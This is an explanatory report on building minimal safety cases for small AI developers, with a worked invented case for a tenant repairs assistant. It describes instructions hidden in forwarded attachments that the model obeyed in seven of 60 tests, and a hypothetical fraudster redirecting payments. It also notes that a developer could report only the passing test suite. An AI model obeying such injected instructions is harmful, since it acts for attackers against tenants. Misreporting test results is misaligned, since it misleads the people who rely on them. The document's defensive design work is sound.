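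Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing graders from different companies barely helps. They had pairs of models judge the same statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. When the two models came from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the verdicts. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. In the illustrative figures, too, one suite that catches 80% of flaws leaves a 4.8% chance of a flaw, which is lower than the chance left by two suites that each catch 60% and have a correlation of 0.39.

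#### Tests

Safety tests often disagree, which may look like the independence that a shared pool of tests needs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four tests. Agreement between the tests was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama-3.1-8B had the best of 18 scores on AgentHarm, a test of malicious requests, and the second worst on a test of hidden instructions.

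That disagreement arises largely because the tests cover different harms. A test of malicious requests and a test of hidden instructions do not give a developer two chances to catch the same flaw. The second suite in the calculation has to look for the same flaws as the first, but in a different way.

If a pool buys a second test suite with different questions but scores it with the same kind of AI judge, the second suite may miss the same problems as the first. Desai and colleagues found that two tests tended to rank models alike if an AI judge scored both, and that sharing this scoring method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. Nobody appears to have made comparable measurements for human reviewers of AI safety cases.

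### The case for shared tests

For most tiny developers, the realistic alternative to a shared check is no outside check. At the prices estimated for a pool, reviewing 50 products would cost $1.65 million, less than four bespoke reviews. The shared suite would catch six of the ten flawed products, while four bespoke reviews of randomly chosen products would catch fewer than one on average.

Shared tests are also likely to be better built than a small team's own. Even Google DeepMind called some thresholds in the tests it wrote for its own safety case "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take its human comparison figures "with a pinch of salt". Popular public tests also get more outside scrutiny than private ones. Outsiders found the weakness in R-Judge's scoring because anyone can download and rerun the test. If five engineers made the same mistake in a private test, it could easily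 go unnoticed for years.

Standard questions make comparison possible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve large AI companies on the same 65 criteria. Totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, which makes it hard to argue that higher standards are impractical. Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Twelve separate reviews with different questions might not have shown either result. The comparison left out some detail, though, because Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was.

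A standard test suite is harder to tailor to one product than a bespoke review is, but only if someone other than the developer chooses the suite. Li and colleagues catalogue 40 safety tests for agents, so a developer has many to choose from. Suppose a flawed product has a 40% chance of passing each of four suites, and the results are independent. A developer who runs all four has an 87% chance of getting at least one pass, and could report only that result. The pool or the customer should therefore choose the suite before anyone sees a score.

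Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard audit process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and widen the scope when they notice a problem. They also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" without high quality standards. A pool of small developers has good reason to give its reviewer the same freedom. The common tests provide a minimum level of scrutiny for every member, and the reviewer can spend the remaining time on whatever is unusual about each product.

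### What recovers the most assurance per day

A short hazard session with outsiders is probably the best use of the first extra day, because it addresses the two losses that no test suite can make up for. Two outsiders each spend two hours reading the ten-page safety case alone and writing down their doubts. They then meet two of the engineers for another two hours. This takes twelve person-hours in total, or one and a half working days.

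One outsider should have experience of AI or safety work, since experienced members of the Google DeepMind review team found more on first reading. The other should know the setting, because Gaikwad argues that only evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers' can find the harms a fixed list misses. For the dental assistant, that might be a receptionist from a clinic that doesn't use it, preferably one whose patients often write in other languages. Four questions would cover most of what the reviewers found in Google DeepMind's case.

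- What could this product do to a patient that is not in the hazard log?
- Does the claim promise anything that the evidence doesn't cover?
- Which parts of the product did no test touch?
- Has anything ever happened, in any industry, that contradicts one of the assumptions?

If the session exposed half of the flaws that the shared suite misses, the chance of a remaining flaw would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%, most of the way to the 3.6% left after a bespoke review. If it exposed only a quarter, the chance would fall to 7.0%. Nobody has measured the share, but even a quarter would be well worth a day and a half.

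Private tests that change regularly are the next best investment, because they make it harder to tune a product to the suite and they bring in ideas from many teams. If 50 developers each spent about half a day a year writing 20 tests based on failures in their own products, the pool would get 1,000 tests a year. Every three months, the pool's manager would draw 250 at random, run them on all the products and then retire them, because the prompts will appear in each developer's logs.

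Retiring the tests makes quarterly results harder to compare, since the new set may be easier or harder. The manager can correct for this by running both sets on the same few downloaded models, which never change. If those models fail 10% of the old tests and 15% of the new ones, the new set is harder, and a developer whose failure rate rises by a similar amount has probably not made its product worse.

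## What does a complete minimal safety case look like?

The safety case below is an argument that an AI assistant for tenants is safe enough to use for one year. The case is invented, including its test results and costs, but the published studies it cites are real. Five engineers could produce something like it in about three months.

### The system and the claim

The engineers have adapted an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters to answer tenants' messages and help them file repair requests. They fine-tuned it on 3,000 repair conversations that they wrote themselves, and they run it on their own servers. Their customers are six housing associations (non-profit landlords) in England, whose tenants have about 10,000 conversations a month with the assistant. The assistant can read the logged-in tenant's repair requests and draft new ones, which the tenant files by pressing a button.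 The software passes any message that isn't in English to a housing officer.

The top claim reads: "From 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028, version 1.4 of the repairs assistant is safe enough for logged-in tenants of the six listed associations to report repairs in English." The case defines "safe enough" as staying within a set limit for each hazard. The associations agreed to the limits before testing began, so nobody could choose a limit to fit a result.

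| Hazard | Limit |
|---|---|
| A tenant reports an immediate danger to life and gets no emergency instructions | Fewer than 0.1 expected in the year |
| A tenant mentions suicide or self-harm and the software alerts nobody | At most 2% of such messages |
| The assistant shows one tenant's personal data to another | Its permissions make this impossible |
| Instructions hidden in an attachment take over the assistant | It can't file, change or read anything without the tenant's authority |
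| Someone uses the model's general abilities to cause harm | No more help than the original model, which anyone can download |

An immediate danger means a smell of gas, signs of carbon monoxide, fire, exposed live wiring or a structure about to collapse. The law defines an emergency more broadly. Since 27 October 2025, social landlords in England have had to investigate and repair all emergency hazards within set times, according to the government's *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Awaab's Law* (2026) gives them 24 hours to make such a hazard safe. In its examples, widespread mould is an emergency if the tenant is pregnant and has breathing symptoms, but a less urgent hazard if two adults with no known health conditions live there.

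A tenant may not think to mention a pregnancy, so the assistant doesn't judge reports of damp at all. The software puts every report of damp, mould or lost heating on a list that a housing officer reads each morning and evening, including weekends. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary". This one would if nobody read the list, so the engineers made reading it a written duty of each association, and they check every week that it is being done.

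### Missed emergencies

Most tenants call when there is an emergency, and the associations' old messages suggest that tenants report an immediate danger in only about five conversations a month. The engineers collected 600 varied test messages, and the model flagged all of them. By the rule of three, its miss rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%. At a 0.5% miss rate, five emergencies a month would lead to 0.025 misses a month, or one every 40 months.

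That comes to 0.3 missed emergencies a year, three times the agreed limit, so the engineers can't release the assistant on this evidence. At that rate, it would have a 26% chance of missing at least one of the year's 60 emergencies.

#### Do the tests resemble real messages?

The calculation also depends on the test messages being as hard as real ones. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's health assistant recognised textbook emergencies, such as a stroke, in all 128 responses. But in 33 of 64 responses about a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes, it told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital. A housing assistant could similarly recognise "I can smell gas" but miss "we've all had headaches since the boiler was serviced".

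Real users also leave out information. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 16 of 30 sampled conversations between volunteers and medical chatbots, the opening message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed.

The engineers therefore took 200 of their tests from the associations' old messages, with personal details removed. Tenants wrote another 200 after looking at a picture of a problem, without being told what the problem was. Housing officers wrote the last 200 and added false reassurance to some of them, such as a neighbour saying that all boilers smell like that. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that reassurance from family or friends changed the advice in borderline cases, usually towards less urgent care.

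#### What a keyword rule adds

The engineers then wrote a backup rule in about 40 lines of ordinary code. If a message contains any of 60 words or phrases, such as "gas", "sparks" or "carbon monoxide", the software immediately shows fixed emergency instructions and alerts a duty officer, whatever the model does. For gas, the instructions tell the tenant to contact the National Gas Helpline, as the ministry's guidance advises.

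By itself, the rule catches 540 of the 600 test messages and misses the other 10%. A message too vague to contain a listed word is probably harder for the model too, so the safety case can't assume that the model and the rule fail independently. It therefore can't multiply the two miss rates, 0.5% and 10%, to claim one missed emergency in 400 months. In the worst case, every message the model misses also lacks a listed word, and the rule adds nothing.

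Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a sounder way to count a simple backup towards a system's reliability. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby proved that multiplying the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect gives a cautious estimate of how often both fail, because it treats an imperfect backup as if it failed every time the main system did.

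The keyword rule can't catch every emergency, but it might catch every one in messages that contain a listed word. The engineers therefore calculate the risk separately for messages with and without a listed word.

- **With a listed word (4.5 a month).** The model missed none of the 540 tests of this kind, so its miss rate is probably below 0.56%. The engineers put the chance of a fault in the rule at 5%. The product, 4.5 × 0.56% × 5%, is about 0.00125 missed emergencies a month.
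- **Without a listed word (0.5 a month).** Only the model can catch these. It missed none of 60 tests, but that limits its miss rate only to 5%, and 0.5 × 5% is 0.025 a month.

The rule doesn't improve the total, but the engineers now know which messages to test. Tenants and housing officers wrote 540 more messages with no listed word, which took nine hours at one a minute, and the model flagged all of them. With no misses in 600 tests of this kind, the limit falls to 0.5%, and the expected number of missed emergencies from these messages falls to 0.0025 a month.

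| Evidence | Missed emergencies per year, at most | Average time between them | Chance of at least one in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 600 tests | About 0.3 | Just over 3 years | About a quarter |
| Model and keyword rule, same 600 tests | About 0.3 | Just over 3 years | About a quarter |
| Model and keyword rule, 540 more tests without listed words | 0.045 | 22 years | 4% |

The final figure is less than half the limit. Two of its inputs are uncertain, so the engineers recalculated the total with higher values for each. If the chance of a fault in the rule were 20% instead of 5%, the total would be 0.09 a year, just inside the limit. The other uncertain input is the share of emergencies without a listed word. The engineers compiled the word list from 100 old messages and checked it on another 100, ten of which contained no listed word. With a sample that small, the true share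 could be about 18%, which would give 0.07 a year. If it were 30%, the total would just exceed the limit.

The rule also flags about 300 harmless conversations a month because they contain a listed word, as in a question about a gas bill. Checking them at two minutes each takes duty officers ten hours a month. An officer who sees 60 false alarms for every real one may stop reading the flagged conversations carefully.

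#### The duty officer's phone

To test whether alerts would be answered, the engineers sent 20 practice alerts at random times. One went unanswered for 26 minutes because the officer's phone was off. If one in 20 real alerts is answered late, that will happen about every four months, far more often than the assistant is likely to miss an emergency.

The engineers added a second phone that rings after five minutes, and officers answered the next 40 practice alerts within ten minutes. But 40 successes are too few to rule out late responses to one in every 14 alerts. The agreed limit therefore covers only the emergency instructions, which the software sends at once, and the case lists late responses as an open defeater.

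*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording such doubts. The engineers' card for the most serious one, slightly shortened, looks like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The claim that at most 0.5% of emergencies without a listed word go unnoticed |
| Why does it matter? | Nothing but the model can catch these messages, and a miss could kill someone |
| Who raised it? | A housing officer from outside the project |
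| When could it happen? | When a danger develops slowly, or a tenant describes symptoms instead of a cause |
| Where does it apply? | The model's emergency check, at all six associations |
| How do we respond? | Add every real example to the tests; compare emergency callouts with earlier messages; accept the remaining risk until 31 January 2028 |

### The other four hazards

#### A tenant in crisis

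Some tenants mention suicide while complaining about a cold flat or a letter about rent arrears. The associations estimate that this happens in eight conversations a month. The software looks for a list of phrases, and the model separately checks every message for signs of crisis. Either check alerts a trained officer and shows the tenant a crisis line number.

A mental health nurse wrote 150 test messages, and the software missed three. The engineers fixed the faults and asked for 150 new messages, because passing the old ones would have shown only that they had fixed those failures. The software missed none of the new ones, so its miss rate is probably below 2%. That just meets the limit but could still mean one missed message every six months.

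The nurse placed half of the statements inside long complaints about repairs, because irrelevant detail can hide a crisis. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with a message from a patient with suicidal thoughts, it showed its crisis banner in all 16 responses to the plain message, but in none of the 16 when the patient also reported normal laboratory results.

The main open defeater is that tenants may hint at their feelings in ways the nurse did not think of. The engineers considered arguing that the assistant is at least safer than the old web form, which alerted nobody. Lee and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for a chatbot that replaces a human helpdesk. But tenants may confide more in something that replies, so the assistant could receive messages that nobody would have typed into a form.

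Such comparisons also need a lot of data. In Lee and colleagues' worked example, an AI system and a human reviewer disagreed on 2.8% of 200 invented tenders, while two human reviewers disagreed on 3.0%. That gap is less than one tender. The engineers therefore mention the web form as a reason for accepting the remaining risk and don't count it as evidence that the assistant is safe.

#### Leaked personal data

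The software adds the logged-in tenant's account number to every request for records, so the model can't request another tenant's records. An engineer logged in as one invented tenant and tried all 14 available operations on another's records, and the record system rejected every attempt. The model can't repeat real personal details from its fine-tuning conversations either, because the engineers invented those conversations.

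One defeater remains open. A violent former partner who knows a tenant's password could log in and see when the tenant will be at home for a repair. The software now sends a code to the tenant's phone whenever someone logs in from a new device, but this won't stop a person who has access to the phone.

#### Instructions hidden in attachments

Tenants attach photographs and letters, and an attacker could hide instructions in a letter that a tenant innocently forwards. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models don't distinguish instructions from data, so developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely. David C recommends limits that don't depend on the model, and says that while a model reads material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that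 person.

The assistant follows this principle. The stranger who wrote the letter has no right to file a repair request, so the assistant can't file one until the tenant presses the button. When the engineers hid instructions in 60 attachments, the model followed those in seven, but it still couldn't file, change or read anything without the tenant's authority. The software also warns the engineers when the model attempts a forbidden action, because an attacker will probably fail several times before succeeding.

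The open defeater is that a repair contractor might use its own AI system to read tenants' requests, and an instruction copied into the description could take over that system. The associations have agreed to tell the engineers before any contractor starts using such a system.

#### Misuse of the model's general abilities

A tenant, or someone with a stolen password, could ask the assistant for help with fraud or hacking. The engineers can't argue that their model is too weak to help, because it scores 85% on the mathematics test MATH, well above the GPT-4o score in METR's template. They claim only that it gives no more help than the original model.

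Fine-tuning nearly made this claim false because it weakened the model's refusals, as it did in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The engineers' first fine-tuned version complied with 17% of 300 harmful requests, compared with 4% for the original model. After they added refusals to the training data and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5%. That is three more requests than the original complied with, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

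Tenants can send at most 40 messages a day, so a criminal who could download the original model would have little reason to use the assistant. The unresolved defeater is that the original model might be more dangerous than anyone knows. One named engineer checks for new evaluations of that model every three months.

### Checking, cost and release

Two engineers each took half of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step and then criticised the other's list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review done the same way, which found undefined terms and missing "side warrants" (the reasons why one step supports the next), among other faults. The first draft of the tenants' case had both of these faults. It didn't define an emergency. It also didn't explain why a tenant would get help once the software sent an alert, so the engineers began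 sending practice alerts.

They also bought 12 days of work from a reviewer whom they share with 19 other small developers. The reviewer reran a sample of the tests, wrote 100 new emergency messages and tried to bypass the permissions. This exposed a serious flaw. The keyword rule could not check a photograph sent without text, and the model advised a tenant with a scorched socket to wait for an appointment. The software now passes such messages to the duty officer. After the review, the engineers raised their estimate of the chance of a fault in the rule from 1% to 5%.

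| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Describe the system and list its hazards | 3 |
| Test emergencies and build the keyword rule | 9 |
| Test messages from tenants in crisis | 4 |
| Test permissions and data leaks | 4 |
| Test hidden instructions | 4 |
| Test refusals and retrain the model | 4 |
| Run a four-week trial at one association | 6 |
| Write the argument and the other records | 4 |
| Hold a hazard session with outsiders, then fix and retest | 5 |
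| Make the release decision | 1 |
| **Total** | **44** |

At $600 a day, the 44 days cost $26,400. The reviewer costs $45,000, and the nurse and the tenants who wrote messages cost $2,000. Keeping the case up to date takes another 1.5 days a month, or $10,800 over the year. The total is $84,200, about 70 cents for each of the year's 120,000 conversations.

The trial showed how many false alarms the keyword rule causes and that the officers read their lists. It was too small to show whether the assistant misses emergencies, since one association would expect fewer than one emergency in four weeks.

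An engineer who hadn't written the argument signed the release decision: "We will release version 1.4 on 1 February 2027. We accept that the software may miss a tenant in crisis up to twice a year, and that duty officers will sometimes respond late. One of us wanted 600 crisis tests before release, but agreed to go ahead on condition that we finish them by 1 May."

#### What would withdraw the case

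If any of these events occurs, the engineers switch the assistant off and tenants go back to the web form.

- A tenant reports an immediate danger and gets no emergency instructions.
- The keyword rule or the alerts stop working for more than ten minutes.
- Emergencies average more than 11 a month over three months, or at least three in ten lack a listed word. Either would push the expected number of missed emergencies above the limit.
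- Anyone changes the model, its permissions or the group of customers without updating the case.
- The case reaches its end date.

A single missed emergency is enough because, if the case is right, the chance of one in the year is at most 4%. If one happens, an error in the case is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

The engineers also need a way to find urgent reports that the assistant missed. Only one in 2,000 conversations involves an immediate danger, so reading a random sample won't work. Instead, each time an association sends out an emergency repair team, the software checks whether the tenant had written to the assistant in the previous two days. This would catch a missed report if the tenant later phoned, but not if they never did.

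### How credible is it?

The table marks each part of the case against the four tests of credibility.

| Part of the case | Specific claim | Evidence that would look different if the claim were false | Doubts listed and answered | Outsider tried to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strong |
| Tenant in crisis | Strong | Weak | Adequate | Weak |
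| Leaked personal data | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Strong |
| Hidden instructions | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Strong |
| Misuse of general abilities | Weak | Adequate | Adequate | Weak |

The two parts of the case based on permissions have the strongest support. If the record system allowed a forbidden operation, an engineer who tried it would see it succeed, so a failed attempt is good evidence that the system blocks it.

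The emergency tests are less decisive. The engineers deliberately weakened the model in 20 ways, and the tests caught 16 of the weakened versions. The engineers rate this evidence as weak because a system that missed 1% of messages would still pass all 150 tests about 22% of the time. The reviewer didn't have the expertise to write better tests.

The claim about misuse is weak because "harm" covers everything from fraud to hacking, and 300 requests can't test all of it. The reviewer also spent no time on this claim. The engineers accept the weakness because the original model is already public, but that shows only that they add little risk. A customer with stricter needs should ask for more evidence.

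### Changing one fact at a time

Each column of this table changes one fact and keeps the rest of the case the same. "Holds" means the engineers can keep the existing evidence.

| Part of the case | Assistant makes payments | Engineers publish the weights | Engineers swap the model | A customer uses it for medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | Holds | Holds | Retest | Fails |
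| Tenant in crisis | Holds | Holds | Retest | Fails |
| Leaked personal data | Retest | Holds | Holds | Retest |
| Hidden instructions | Fails | Holds | Holds | Retest |
| Misuse of general abilities | Retest | Fails | Retest | Retest |

#### The assistant makes payments

Suppose the associations want the assistant to pay compensation for late repairs without asking a member of staff. The model obeyed seven of 60 hidden instructions, so a fraudster who tried ten different attachments would have about a 71% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The tenant's button wouldn't prevent this, because the fraudster may be the tenant. David C advises developers to plan for the most harm an attacker could do with direct access to the payment tool, and says a language model may be unsuitable if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

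The engineers can repair the case by taking the decisions away from the model. Ordinary software can calculate the compensation from the contractor's records, pay only into the bank account already on file and stop at £500 a day. An attacker could then take at most £1,500 between Friday and Monday morning. The new claim would be that the assistant can't pay out more than that, and an engineer could test it in a day.

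#### The engineers publish the weights

The six associations would not notice a difference, because their tenants would still use the assistant with its rule, alerts and permissions. An attacker could practise on a private copy of the model, but the claim about hidden instructions already assumes that some attacks will succeed.

The claim about misuse fails because anyone could use the model without a login or a message limit, and could train away its remaining refusals. The engineers would need to show that their version is no more capable than the original on tests of each serious harm, which they haven't tried to do. Training on real tenants' messages would have created a worse problem, since the model might reproduce personal details and nobody could recall the copies. Another landlord who downloaded the model would not have the keyword rule or the duty officer, so this safety case would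 not cover that landlord's tenants.

#### The engineers swap the model

The keyword rule and the permissions don't depend on which model the engineers use. But if the engineers switch models, they have to fine-tune the new one and repeat every test of what it writes, even if they use the same training data.

The engineers should also compare the new model with the agreed limit, and not only with the old model. Lee and colleagues describe a pattern for updates in which the developer shows "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version, but an update can meet that standard and still break the limit. Suppose the new model misses four of the 600 emergency messages without a listed word, and the old one missed none. By the usual standard this difference is not significant, because chance would produce a split that uneven about 12% of the time. But the upper bound on the miss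 rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the expected number of missed emergencies rises to about 0.11 a year, which is over the limit.

#### A customer uses it for medical questions

If a medical practice wanted the assistant to answer patients, the top claim would not apply, because it covers only tenants reporting repairs. The emergency calculation would no longer hold either. If 2% of 10,000 monthly conversations were emergencies, there would be 200 a month instead of five.

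They would also be harder to recognise. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even the lowest rate, 8%, would mean 16 mishandled emergencies a month. A keyword rule would help less than it does with gas, because many patients with minor complaints also mention pain or breathlessness.

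The engineers should turn the customer down until they have run a trial with real people, appointed a clinical safety officer and written a new list of hazards. Better scores on written tests would not be enough. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical problems and let some of them consult one of three chatbots. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures.
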